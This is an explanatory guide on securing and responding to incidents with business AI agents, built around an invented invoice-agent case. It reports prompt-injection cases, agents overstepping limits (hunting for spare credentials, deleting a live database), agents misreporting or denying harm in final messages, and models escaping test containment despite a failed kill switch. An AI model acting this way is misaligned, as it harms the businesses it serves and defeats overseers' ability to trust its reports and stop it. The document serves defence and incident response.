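On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The US agency, CISA (2026), summarised it as advice to limit agents' autonomy and use several layers of defence. The Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, published the full text, which sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

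| Risk category | What can go wrong | Scenario in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An intruder uses a procurement agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up leaves permissions too loose | A support agent keeps relying on permission checks made when it started |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its operator didn't intend | A software-update agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asked it to |
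| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs hide the source of an error |

The categories overlap. The software-update agent deletes the logs partly because it has write access to almost everything, which is also a privilege risk.

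ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving agents the narrowest possible access, with credentials that expire when the job is complete. High-impact actions should need a new credential issued at the time of the action, and the system should check permission on every request. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, so that an agent can't decide for itself that a deletion is too minor to need it.

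The guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But in Baron's survey, 41% of respondents said their organisations already used agents for infrastructure or IT operations. The agencies advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. For the invoice agent, that could mean delaying each change of bank details by a day so that somebody has time to phone the supplier.

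### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

An agent saves little work if it has to ask about everything, and it may be of little use to a company that allows it only trivial tasks. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode, which interrupts them less often, complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users chose auto mode and may have been more productive anyway, but fewer interruptions probably help.

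Some limits, however, give the agent more freedom. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer needed permission for commands that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. The redesigned invoice agent can correct addresses overnight without asking anyone, because any damage it does will be limited and easy to repair.

For other tasks, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with little access and gains more as its operators learn how it behaves. The invoice agent might begin by proposing address changes for a person to enter. After 300 proposals without an error, the company could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%. If a wrong address costs $20 to fix, errors would then cost less than 20 cents per change on average, and it makes sense to let the agent work alone.

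The same record wouldn't justify giving the agent control of bank details. If a mistake there loses $50,000, a 1% error rate has an expected cost of $500 per change. Skipping a $5 review would make sense only if the error rate were below 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 changes without an error, and few accounts departments make that many. A good record can therefore justify wider access fairly quickly where mistakes are cheap and reversible, but actions where mistakes are expensive may need approval indefinitely.

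People often widen an agent's access without keeping a record. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which could mean they had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, although The Decoder considers the increase in interruptions small. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or time pressure more than trust. The company should therefore count the errors people found when they checked the work, rather than the number of times people clicked "allow".

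An agent's record also applies only to the setup that produced it. A new model, a new connector or a change to the saved prompt can alter how the agent behaves, so after any of these the company should let the agent only propose changes until it has built up a new record.

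## Detecting a failing agent and stopping it

Access limits reduce the damage, but someone still has to notice a failing agent and stop it. The redesigned invoice agent could enter 20 wrong addresses a day for weeks without exceeding any of its limits. The original agent, whose key can also change bank details, could cause a large payment to go to a stranger in one night.

### Why these failures are hard to see

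A failing agent may produce none of the signs of a break-in that security teams usually look for, such as repeated wrong passwords, a login from an unusual country or known malicious software. It runs on its usual server at its usual hour, and its key permits every request it makes. If the agent changes bank account details because of a planted instruction, the entry in the purchasing system's log looks just like one for a legitimate correction.

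Sometimes only the sequence of steps looks wrong. Suppose the invoice agent normally reads about 30 supplier records a night, but one night it reads all 4,000 and then posts a summary containing a picture from an outside website. The purchasing system logs the reads and the internal web page stores the picture, so an administrator who checks only one of them would probably miss the theft.

The logs may not even show that an agent acted. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Aembit sponsored, 68% of respondents said their organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit sells access management for software, so it benefits from this finding, but one would also expect this result when agents use people's accounts. If the invoice agent searched a mailbox at 2 a.m. using the analyst's account, the search could look like the analyst's own work.

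Zenity, the security firm whose researchers found SalesBleed, sponsored another Alliance survey, which had 445 responses. According to a second-hand account of the survey, 58% of incidents took five hours or more to detect and contain. At 10 actions a minute, an agent could take 3,000 actions in five hours. The 58% may be a share of companies rather than of incidents, because surveys like this usually ask about each respondent's organisation. The figure also combines the time taken to notice a problem, which better alerts can shorten, with the time taken to work out how to switch the agent off, which practice can shorten.

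People outside the IT department may be the first to notice signs of a failing agent. In the forgotten-agent example, the clerk who keeps correcting the same account number has enough evidence to detect the failure, but probably blames the software or a colleague. Staff and suppliers need somewhere to report errors like this, and whoever receives the reports has to know that an agent could be the cause.

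### What to log

An investigator needs to know who asked for an action, what the agent had read, which tool it called and which credential it used.

| What to record | Example from the invoice agent | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and requester | The nightly schedule, or a webhook call and its sender | Whether anyone with authority asked |
| Text the agent read | The emails, saved prompt and notes, each with its source | Whether somebody planted an instruction |
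| Tool call | A change to one supplier's account number, with the old and new values | What the company has to undo |
| Credential | The supplier-records key, by its identifier | Whose authority the action used |
| Result | Accepted, refused or failed | Whether a limit held |
| Versions | The model, prompt and tools in use that night | Whether the failure followed a change |

The log should contain the key's identifier but never the key itself, because otherwise anyone who can read the log can use the key.

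These records are far more useful if a run number links them. The harness can attach the number to every tool call, and the purchasing system or the gateway in front of it can store the number with each change. An investigator who finds a wrong account number can then look up the run that produced it and read the emails that were in the context. Without a run number, the investigator has to match the records by time, which is difficult when several runs overlap.

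The harness has to write the log, because a model's own account of what it did, like the PocketOS agent's, is weak evidence. The log should also be kept where the agent can't change or delete entries.

Full logs also create a risk, because they copy everything the agent read, including bank details and perhaps salaries. A thief might prefer the log to the original systems. The company could limit the full text to a few investigators and delete it after, say, six months, while keeping the much smaller records of tool calls for years. Thirty days would be too short, because the agent in the forgotten-agent example made its error in the fifth month by following a rule from the migration. Each saved note should therefore carry the date and number of the run that wrote it, so that investigators can trace an old rule even after the full text is deleted.

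### Signals for each failure

A signal that detects one kind of failure may not detect another. A forgotten agent can behave just as it did on its first day, so a search for unusual behaviour won't find it. Checking the project register will, as long as people keep the register accurate.

| What went wrong | Useful signal | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody retired the agent | Runs continue after the project closes | The register is out of date |
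| An outsider planted an instruction | After reading an email, the agent contacts a new web address or requests far more records than usual | A supplier has changed its invoice format |
| A colleague exceeded their authority | The agent makes a change that the requester couldn't make directly | The colleague is covering for someone |
| The agent overreached | It uses a tool or credential outside its task, often just after a failed call | The task changed and nobody updated the list |
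| A thief used the agent's key | The purchasing system records a change for which the harness has no tool call | The harness failed to save part of its log |

Key theft looks the same in the purchasing system's log as the other cases, although it isn't a failure of the agent. The comparison in the last row is one of the few checks that can quickly tell them apart, and ordinary software can run it every few minutes.

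An alert on the number of records changed is easy to set up. If the agent usually changes fewer than ten a night, an alert at 15 would catch a misread instruction that affects hundreds of suppliers. It wouldn't catch an attacker who changes a single account number. To catch that, the company can automatically notify the supplier whenever its bank account changes, because the supplier knows whether it has moved banks and the company's own monitoring can't establish this. The notice has to go to the supplier's old contact details, since an attacker may have changed the current ones too.

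Decoys produce few false alarms. The company could add a fake supplier whose record no task requires anyone to change, and leave a worthless key, which security specialists call a honeytoken, in a folder the agent can read. An agent that searches for a spare credential after a failed login, as the one at PocketOS did, might try the decoy and set off an alert before it finds a real credential. Decoys won't detect an attack on one real supplier.

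Refused requests are also worth reading. If the gateway refuses the redesigned agent's request to change a bank account, no money is at risk, but something led the model to make the request. The cause may have been a planted instruction that the attacker will send to other companies, or to a less restricted agent in the same company.

Companies with many agents will want another language model to go through all this material, as the leading AI developers already do. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models. Painter said developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because there is so much data. In guidance published in October 2026, US agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. A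 monitoring model that reads the same invoice as the agent may be misled by the same planted text. Ordinary software can handle the comparisons and decoys, while the monitoring model looks for odd sequences of permitted steps and a person judges the alerts.

### The order of containment

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before its cause is known. It differs from planned retirement, in which an administrator can suspend an agent and wait weeks to see who complains. For an agent that may be doing harm now, a sensible order is:

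1. Disable every trigger and pause any run in progress.
2. Revoke all the agent's credentials.
3. Block its outgoing traffic.
4. Freeze the queues it feeds and the other agents it works with.
5. Copy the logs, memory and settings before anyone wipes or rebuilds anything.

Disabling the triggers takes seconds and prevents new runs, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the agent's credentials. Revoking the credentials stops both the agent and the thief. The team should revoke all of them together, including any that the agent could only read, because a thief who loses one credential will try the others. The Drift intruder searched stolen records for such credentials.

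Blocking an agent's traffic helps while the revocation takes effect and stops the agent from sending out data it has already read. Work the agent left in queues can still do damage after the agent has stopped. For example, a false account number does no financial harm until the payment system uses it. Sub-agents may have their own access tokens and can continue the last task they received.

Copying the evidence is last on the list because the other steps are more urgent, but a second person can start on it immediately. The current run's context may exist only in the server's memory, so deleting the server could destroy the only copy of the text that misled the agent. Pausing the run usually preserves that text. If the platform has no pause function and the agent is still changing records, the team should stop the run even if the text is lost.

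The order should depend on the circumstances. If a payment run starts in ten minutes, freezing it comes first, because a bank transfer is much harder to reverse than a database entry.

Hengesbaugh (2026), a data and cybersecurity lawyer, writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested plans for ransomware and stolen credentials, but few have updated them for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh recommends starting with a published framework from the Coalition for Secure AI.

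The most useful part of a plan for stopping an agent may be the list of people who can act without asking permission. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* advises organisations to settle in advance which protections run automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. The guide is about outside attackers who use automated tools. It cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, and another firm's finding that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes. An agent already has its access and can do harm sooner than that, so waiting for the usual approvals is at least as risky with an agent as with an outside attacker.

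The FBI also suggests a small exercise that a company could start this week. The person who runs an essential service and the person who protects it choose two protections, test each one, and then repeat an everyday task to check that the service still works. For the invoice agent, they could disable its key for five minutes and check that the accounts team can still pay a supplier. If the payment fails, the company learns before an incident that something else depends on the key.

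### Why revocation can lag

Revoking an agent's credential doesn't always stop the agent at once, because some services accept an access token until it expires. If the token is valid for another 60 minutes and the agent takes 10 actions a minute, it can take up to 600 more actions after an administrator revokes its access.

| How the service checks the token | Longest delay | Further actions at 10 a minute |
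|---|---|---|
| Checks only the expiry time, with 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | 600 |
| Checks only the expiry time, with 15 minutes left | 15 minutes | 150 |
| Asks the issuer, but reuses each answer for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Asks the issuer about every request | Almost none | Few or none |

The figure of 600 actions is an upper limit. If the provider issues one-hour tokens and the team revokes access at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average, enough for 300 actions. The redesigned gateway's cap of 20 changes a day would lower the limit.

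A short delay in revoking an agent's access can give the agent another hour of access. Suppose the agent's access token has five minutes left when the alarm comes, and the administrator spends ten minutes looking for the agent's owner. During that time, the agent's software uses its refresh token to get a new access token, which lasts another 60 minutes. If the administrator had revoked the grant immediately, the agent's access would have ended within five minutes.

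Checking every request with the issuer almost removes the lag, but it slows each request slightly, and nothing works when the issuer has an outage. Tokens that expire sooner are a reasonable compromise for most agents. A service that can move money or delete data probably justifies checking every request.

The invoice agent has one credential of each kind. The purchasing system issued the API key and looks it up on every request, so cancelling the key there should take effect on the next request. The mailbox token may keep working for up to an hour. During that hour, a thief could read invoices but not change suppliers' records, unless the invoices contained something that helped them do so. The mailbox provider may also let an administrator end all open sessions, which Huntress advised doing after the Klue breach.

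### The first hour with the invoice agent

Suppose it is day 20 of the migration and the company has never redesigned the agent. At 9:00 a supplier's bookkeeper phones to ask why the supplier received a notice about a new bank account when it hasn't changed banks. A clerk looks up the record and finds that the account number was changed at 2:14 a.m. using the agent's key. The next payment run starts at 10:00 and includes $40,000 for that supplier.

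The team doesn't yet know, or need to know, whether someone deceived the agent, the analyst set it up badly, or a thief has a copy of the key.

At 9:04 the accounts manager puts the payment run on hold because the business could lose money through it within the hour. The administrator on call then switches off the nightly schedule and the webhook. The run history shows that a webhook call started another run at 9:02, so the administrator pauses that run and leaves its server in place.

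By 9:12 the administrator has cancelled the API key and confirmed that the purchasing system refuses a harmless test request made with it. The cancellation also stops a reporting script that shared the key, so somebody will have to produce that morning's report by hand. Next, the administrator revokes the analyst's mailbox grant. The last access token could remain valid until 10:12, so the administrator also asks the provider to end the analyst's sessions, which logs the analyst out in the middle of an email.

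After the agent's outgoing traffic is blocked at 9:18, data can still leave through pictures in the nightly summary, because colleagues' computers request those pictures, not the agent's server. The administrator therefore saves a copy of the summary page and takes the original offline.

The procurement agent that calls the webhook is easy to forget. At 9:25 the administrator pauses it and holds its queue. Meanwhile, a second person copies the agent's saved prompt, notes, settings and run history, along with the purchasing system's log and the emails from the night's run. Nobody deletes a suspicious email, because it may be the best evidence.

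At 9:45 the team compares the logs. If the harness recorded a tool call for the 2:14 change, the agent made it. If there is no such call, somebody probably used a copy of the key. The team then knows where to look next for continuing harm, even though it hasn't established the cause.

| Possibility | What the first hour has already stopped | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deceived the agent | Further runs and changes | The same email could mislead another agent that reads the mailbox |
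| The analyst set it up badly | Further runs and changes | A colleague may have copied the same prompt for another agent |
| A thief has the key | Further changes with that key | The thief may have other credentials |

The accounts manager still has to decide about the payments. The purchasing system's log lists every account number changed with the agent's key since day 1, perhaps a dozen. The manager removes those suppliers from the payment run and pays everyone else at 10:00, and a clerk starts phoning the removed suppliers on numbers recorded before the migration. If the alarm is false, the company has lost a morning of several people's time and delayed a few payments. That loss is small compared with $40,000, so the team was right to act before it understood the cause.

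### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance on incidents in which an agent does something nobody told it to do. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI, so "SI agents" in the guidance include the AI agents that businesses use as well as more capable ones. The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages. The examples in the last column apply them to the invoice agent.

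| Stage | Practice | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | A gateway that can't edit bank details |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | A person on call and a yearly drill |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | An alert for any change without a matching tool call |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Editing the decoy supplier to see whether the alert arrives |
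| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copies of the emails, notes and logs |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Triggers off and credentials revoked |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A narrower key before the next run |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Calls to the suppliers |
| Report | 9. Notify government | A report to the relevant agency, if the case warrants one |
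| Report | 10. Share information publicly | An account that helps other companies |

Much of the first practice is familiar security advice, such as least privilege and a strict list of permitted network connections. Other parts reflect how agents behave, and here NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to restrict communication between agents to intended channels. They also recommend a policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios in advance, and software that carries them out automatically.

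The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the guidance is aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. According to Johnson, the background was that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed over the summer that models had got out of test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. Although the practices only "may also apply" to companies that deploy agents, an NSA press release four days later strongly encouraged every organisation that uses SI to adopt them (NSA, 2026). A small accounts department could reasonably skip the advice on copies of model weights, but the advice on drills and stopping an agent quickly suits it well.

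An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, so such an attack isn't primarily a control incident.

Of the failures that could affect the invoice agent, only overreach clearly fits. A planted instruction comes from an adversary, and a forgotten agent that follows its old prompt is doing what its operator told it to do. The request from the colleague in sales is harder to classify, because someone who asks in good faith is not an adversary, but is not the agent's operator in any useful sense either. If a thief uses a stolen key, the agent may not have acted at all.

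Separating these cases is useful to a developer who wants to know how often models misbehave by themselves, because that count shouldn't include the ones that an attacker steered. But at 9:12 on day 20 the administrator can't tell which definition applies, and cancelling the key is right in every case. A company that adopts the ten practices should use one response plan for all suspicious agent behaviour and classify the incident once it has the evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, is similarly broad and covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction. It lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

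The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but foreseeably could have. This category is useful to businesses. If the invoice agent tries to change a bank account unprompted and the gateway blocks it, the company learns, without losing anything, that the agent will attempt such changes.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair in that the practices are meant for the organisation that runs the agent, but it is too strong if it means that they leave third parties out. Practice 8 covers coordinating with affected parties, and the second practice includes setting up channels through which they can send in reports. Those channels could be valuable because a supplier whose payment has gone astray may know before the company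 does. However, the guidance is voluntary, and the supplier can't use it to demand a phone call. The supplier would need other advice on how to protect itself when somebody else's agent has caused the harm.

### The dispute over kill switches

A kill switch is a control that stops an agent immediately. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a restricted training environment at OpenAI reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. The agent ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches that month.

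Supporters of kill switches can point out that a working one would have saved most of those two and a half hours in this incident. Critics can reply that if a leading AI developer's switch failed, other companies shouldn't depend on theirs. Smith (2026) sides with the critics in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, saying that the kill switch is no longer viable but containment still is.

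The main advantage of a kill switch is that nobody has to diagnose the problem before using it. When Yue's agent was deleting emails, switching off the computer worked because the agent was running on that computer. Switching off one computer wouldn't stop an agent that runs in a cloud service and has sub-agents at two other companies. Stopping its main process leaves the sub-agents running, and it doesn't cancel a key that a thief has copied or recall a queued payment. The critics are right that a switch can't contain a failing agent on its own, but it is still a good first step, as is disabling the triggers.

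Some of the disagreement is about what the term covers. A single button that disables the triggers, revokes the credentials and freezes the payment queue does most of what critics want from containment. NIST, NSA and CISA avoid the term in their technical controls and recommend mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity".

Stopping an agent can also do harm, because a sudden stop may leave a batch half updated or shut down a service that customers are using. The less harm a stop would do, the more readily an automatic switch should fire. A false alarm on the invoice agent only delays a night of address corrections, so the company can let software stop it at the first suspicious change. An agent that answers 2,000 customers an hour needs a less drastic measure, such as removing its ability to issue refunds while it keeps answering questions.

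Companies also have to decide who may stop an agent. Johnson reports that the October guidance calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after someone has told them the risks. That makes sense for restarting, since there is time to think, but the delay could be harmful when an agent needs to be stopped. If it takes 20 minutes to reach an executive, an agent taking 10 actions a minute can take 200 more in the meantime. Executives could instead approve a policy beforehand that lets the person on call stop any agent, and keep the decision to restart for themselves.

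A stop switch is hard to trust until someone has tested it. The company can do this by starting a harmless run, stopping it partway, and measuring how long it takes before the next tool call fails. It should also test at night and on weekends, because the invoice agent does most of its work when the office is empty. The company should also have a second, independent way to stop the agent. For the invoice agent, an administrator could cancel its key in the purchasing system, even if the platform that runs the agent has stopped responding.

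## Finding the cause, repairing the damage and reporting it

At 9:45 on day 20, the team finds a tool call for the 2:14 change in the harness log, which means the agent itself changed the supplier's bank account. The team still has to learn why before it can choose a repair.

### Telling the causes apart

The investigator looks for the first wrong action, which may be earlier than the one somebody noticed, and works backwards from it. The supplier complained about the change at 2:14, but the same key may have been used to change another account on day 12. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish between the possible causes.

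| Cause | Text the agent read before the first wrong action | Origin of the request | Credential | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody retired the agent | Ordinary documents and an old saved rule | A schedule whose owner has moved on | Issued for a project that has closed | None to the agent, but its work is over |
| An outsider planted an instruction | An outside document that asks for the action | The outsider | Current, and used for its normal purpose | Often none |
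| A colleague lacked the authority | An open request | A colleague whose own account couldn't make the change | Broader than the colleague's rights | Perhaps a new group of users |
| The agent overreached | Nothing that asks for the action | The owner, who asked for something narrower | Sometimes one from another task | Perhaps a new model, prompt or tool |

The step that needs fixing often comes before the one that did the damage. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's message with a planted demand for a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out the decision made in the step before. When several agents work together, the cause can be further back. In an example from *Agent System Operations* (2026), one agent changes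 a data format, which causes a second agent's tool call to fail and then a third agent's check to fail. All three agents set off alarms, but only the data format needs to be repaired.

Investigators shouldn't assume there was an attacker. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to check 253 public reports of agent incidents against the most detailed sources available, and corrected 76 of them. The sources contradicted two reports, one of which had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and found that human error was the cause. Of the 72 incidents in the study that did harm outside a test, 62 had no attacker and two were prompt injections. Public reports miss injections that nobody noticed, so two is probably too low, but an ordinary mistake is still the more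 likely explanation when a search finds no planted text.

A tool can also change after the company approves it. Wang and colleagues tested a tool whose description changed after approval. When the software recognised approved tools by name, the agent did harm in 15 of 16 sessions. It did no harm in another 16 sessions, where the software checked a hash (a short code computed from the description) before each call. If the log stores that hash, an investigator can see whether the agent was using the approved version at the time of the incident.

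Many logs lack the detail needed to find the cause of a failure. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research agent that gave a user false information. An analyst could use the log to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, leaving a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But the log didn't show which part of the program had read the document, and the analyst had 1,518 places in the code to consider. The paper's tool, Origin, found the right place in all eight attacks tested. It works on applications whose code fixes the order of steps, but not on agents whose model chooses each step. Businesses that run such agents can make the search much easier by logging the name and version of every file the agent retrieves.

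References inside a log need the same care. An agent may record that it took an account number from "input 3", which proves little unless another record shows which email was input 3. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave language models the logs of simulated bank transfers with that link removed. Anthropic's Sonnet still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that depended on the link, and guessed correctly in 22 of those 26. A company that uses a model to read its logs should therefore ask for the record that supports each finding, especially if the finding might be used in a legal dispute.

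### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a new answer from the text in its context. It has no separate record of the computation that produced the action. The answer may be right, as the PocketOS agent's probably was, but a plausible wrong answer would look the same, and an apology contains no information about the cause.

Agents also misreport what happened. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers therefore used ordinary software to check the files, database rows and sent mail. After an agent on Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, it told the customer that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly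 recounts in *Remediation*.

The text an agent writes before acting is better evidence, because hindsight can't have shaped it, but it may not mention the problem. Wang and colleagues had a model review 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them, a tool had returned information that revealed the danger, but the agent's text didn't mention it before the harmful step. Asking another model to read the transcript and identify the faulty step isn't reliable either. Shah cites a best score of about 14% on a 2025 benchmark for this task. Newer models may do better, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no reader of a finished transcript can distinguish a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. Distinguishing them requires changing the suspected cause and running the agent again.

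### Why a replay may not repeat the failure

A model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero removes that randomness, but the output can still vary. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged because the server processes requests in batches and batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. One changed token affects everything after it, as *AgentReplay* (2026) explains, so when rerun, an agent might pick a different tool and never reach the step that did the damage.

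The agent's surroundings can also vary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored copies matched the originals on every check, but 9 of 24 behaved differently from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 of 24 did when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 behaved as they had in the original run.

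A company usually has bigger gaps than this. The mailbox has received new messages since the incident, a clerk has corrected the supplier's record, and the provider may have replaced the model. A single clean replay is therefore weak evidence. If an agent makes a mistake in 30% of runs, there is about a 34% chance (0.7³) that the mistake won't appear in any of three replays, and about a 3% chance that it won't appear in any of ten.

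A better test repeats the run many times and compares it with a copy that lacks only the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues built such pairs for 96 incidents. In the pair for the Replit deletion, the agent's software tests used the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the live database and lost no data in 15 sessions with the temporary one. Across all the pairs, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the suspected cause was present and in at most 1% when it was removed.

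At first, 51 of the 108 reconstructions produced no harm with any of the five models. The researchers later reproduced harm in 39 of them by using older or weaker models, allowing more steps, or adding details that the reports had omitted. The 12 that never produced harm included a version of the deletion by Amazon's Kiro, because the public accounts don't describe what led the agent to delete anything. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a report is wrong.

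The team investigating the invoice agent finds an email from the previous afternoon containing an invoice with a false account number and an instruction to update the record immediately. This looks like a clear case of prompt injection. The team sets up an offline copy of the agent, with simulated services so that no replay can send a real payment, and runs it 20 times on each of three versions of the email. The results, like the rest of the example, are invented.

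| Version of the email | Runs in which the agent changed the account |
|---|---|
| Original | 17 of 20 |
| Instruction replaced by harmless text of the same length | 16 of 20 |
| False account number replaced by the correct one | 0 of 20 |

The planted instruction made almost no difference, because the analyst's saved prompt already told the agent to correct any differences between invoices and supplier records. A false account number on an invoice was enough. The outsider was still attempting fraud, but a perfect filter for planted instructions would have left the company just as exposed. The repair has to stop the agent from changing bank details based on an invoice.

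### Repairing the damage

The team already has a list of the dozen account numbers changed with the agent's key, and adds about 150 addresses to it. It also has to trace copies of this data, because the procurement agent may have passed a false address to a delivery firm, and a colleague may have exported the supplier list to a spreadsheet.

A clean copy is one made before the agent's first wrong action, even if nobody noticed the problem until later. Restoring the whole database to that date would also erase three weeks of correct work by the clerks. It is safer to restore the backup to a separate location, compare it with the live records, and correct only the fields that the agent changed wrongly. For the bank accounts, the clerks rely on their phone calls to the suppliers, because a record from before the migration may be out of date.

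The agent shouldn't repair the damage itself. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the attempt had failed, and lost the user's files by moving them to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to undo the moves, it looked for the files in that folder. An agent that misunderstands the state of a system will base its repairs on the same misunderstanding. Vanlightly recommends backups, older versions of data, and a journal of every operation. The journal can guide the people who do the repair.

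Some actions can't be undone. Suppose an earlier payment run sent $6,200 to one of the false accounts on day 15. The company should immediately ask its bank to recall the money, but the bank may not succeed, and the company will probably still have to pay the real supplier. The company can't unsend messages either, so everyone who received a wrong one needs a correction that says what was wrong and what to do about it.

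The agent's memory needs as much attention as the database. Dehghantanha lists where different kinds of attack persist, and most of those places are relevant here.

| Where altered material can remain | What to do before restarting the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The current session | Save a copy as evidence, then end the session |
| A search index | Remove the false invoice and rebuild the index |
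| Saved memory | Restore notes from before the first wrong action, or start with none |
| Tokens | Confirm that the old ones fail |
| Other agents | Check the procurement agent's notes and queue |
| Update channels for tools | Compare each tool with its approved version |

An agent that starts over with no notes loses what it has learned about the suppliers, but that is a small loss in a 60-day project. If an agent has a year of useful notes, it may be worth checking them one by one.

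### Turning the incident into a test

The company keeps the three versions of the email and a copy of the supplier records as a test, which it runs whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool. This needn't cost much, since rerunning the whole set of reconstructions from Wang and colleagues costs between $0.54 and $47 per model. A newer model they tried, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did no harm in five reconstructions where at least four of the earlier models had.

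The test should also include ordinary invoices, because an agent that refuses all work would pass a test made only of attacks. When Wang and colleagues made GPT-5.6-luna ask a simulated user to confirm actions, it did no harm but finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence.

A block on an action is easier to verify than a change to the prompt. If the company has moved the agent behind a gateway that offers no way to edit bank details, one refused request is good evidence that the block works, provided the gateway accepts a permitted request at the same time. If the company has only changed the prompt, it has to watch the model over many runs, and 60 runs without an error rule out only error rates above about 5%. Warnings have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues added a note after each tool's output that named the danger and its consequence. This cut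 the harm rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 session in 40, but the rate for other models remained as high as 62%. Repeating the rule in the user's message left the harm rate at 67% to 80%.

Before the invoice agent runs again, its owner should be able to confirm that:

- staff have corrected every record it changed wrongly and contacted the people affected
- its old credentials fail and the new ones can't change bank details
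- nobody can find the false invoice in its memory, its index or the agents it works with
- it passes the incident test and still handles ordinary invoices
- a named person has approved the restart and will check its proposals for the first two weeks.

Sometimes the team never finds the cause. Restarting the agent can still be reasonable if the new limits, such as the block on editing bank details, would prevent the same harm whatever the cause was. But if the agent needs the same dangerous permission to do its job, the company should leave it off until the team knows more.

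### What a report should contain

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues published a proposal for what reports of agent security incidents should contain. Two lead authors compared agents with other AI systems and gathered contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, who each wrote or commented within their own field. They didn't survey the experts and count their answers, so the proposal can't show how many supported each item.

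| Part of the report | What the proposal asks for |
|---|---|
| What happened | Messages, reasoning text, data read and written, and where outside data came from |
| Freedom to act | How much autonomy the design allowed, and how much the agent used |
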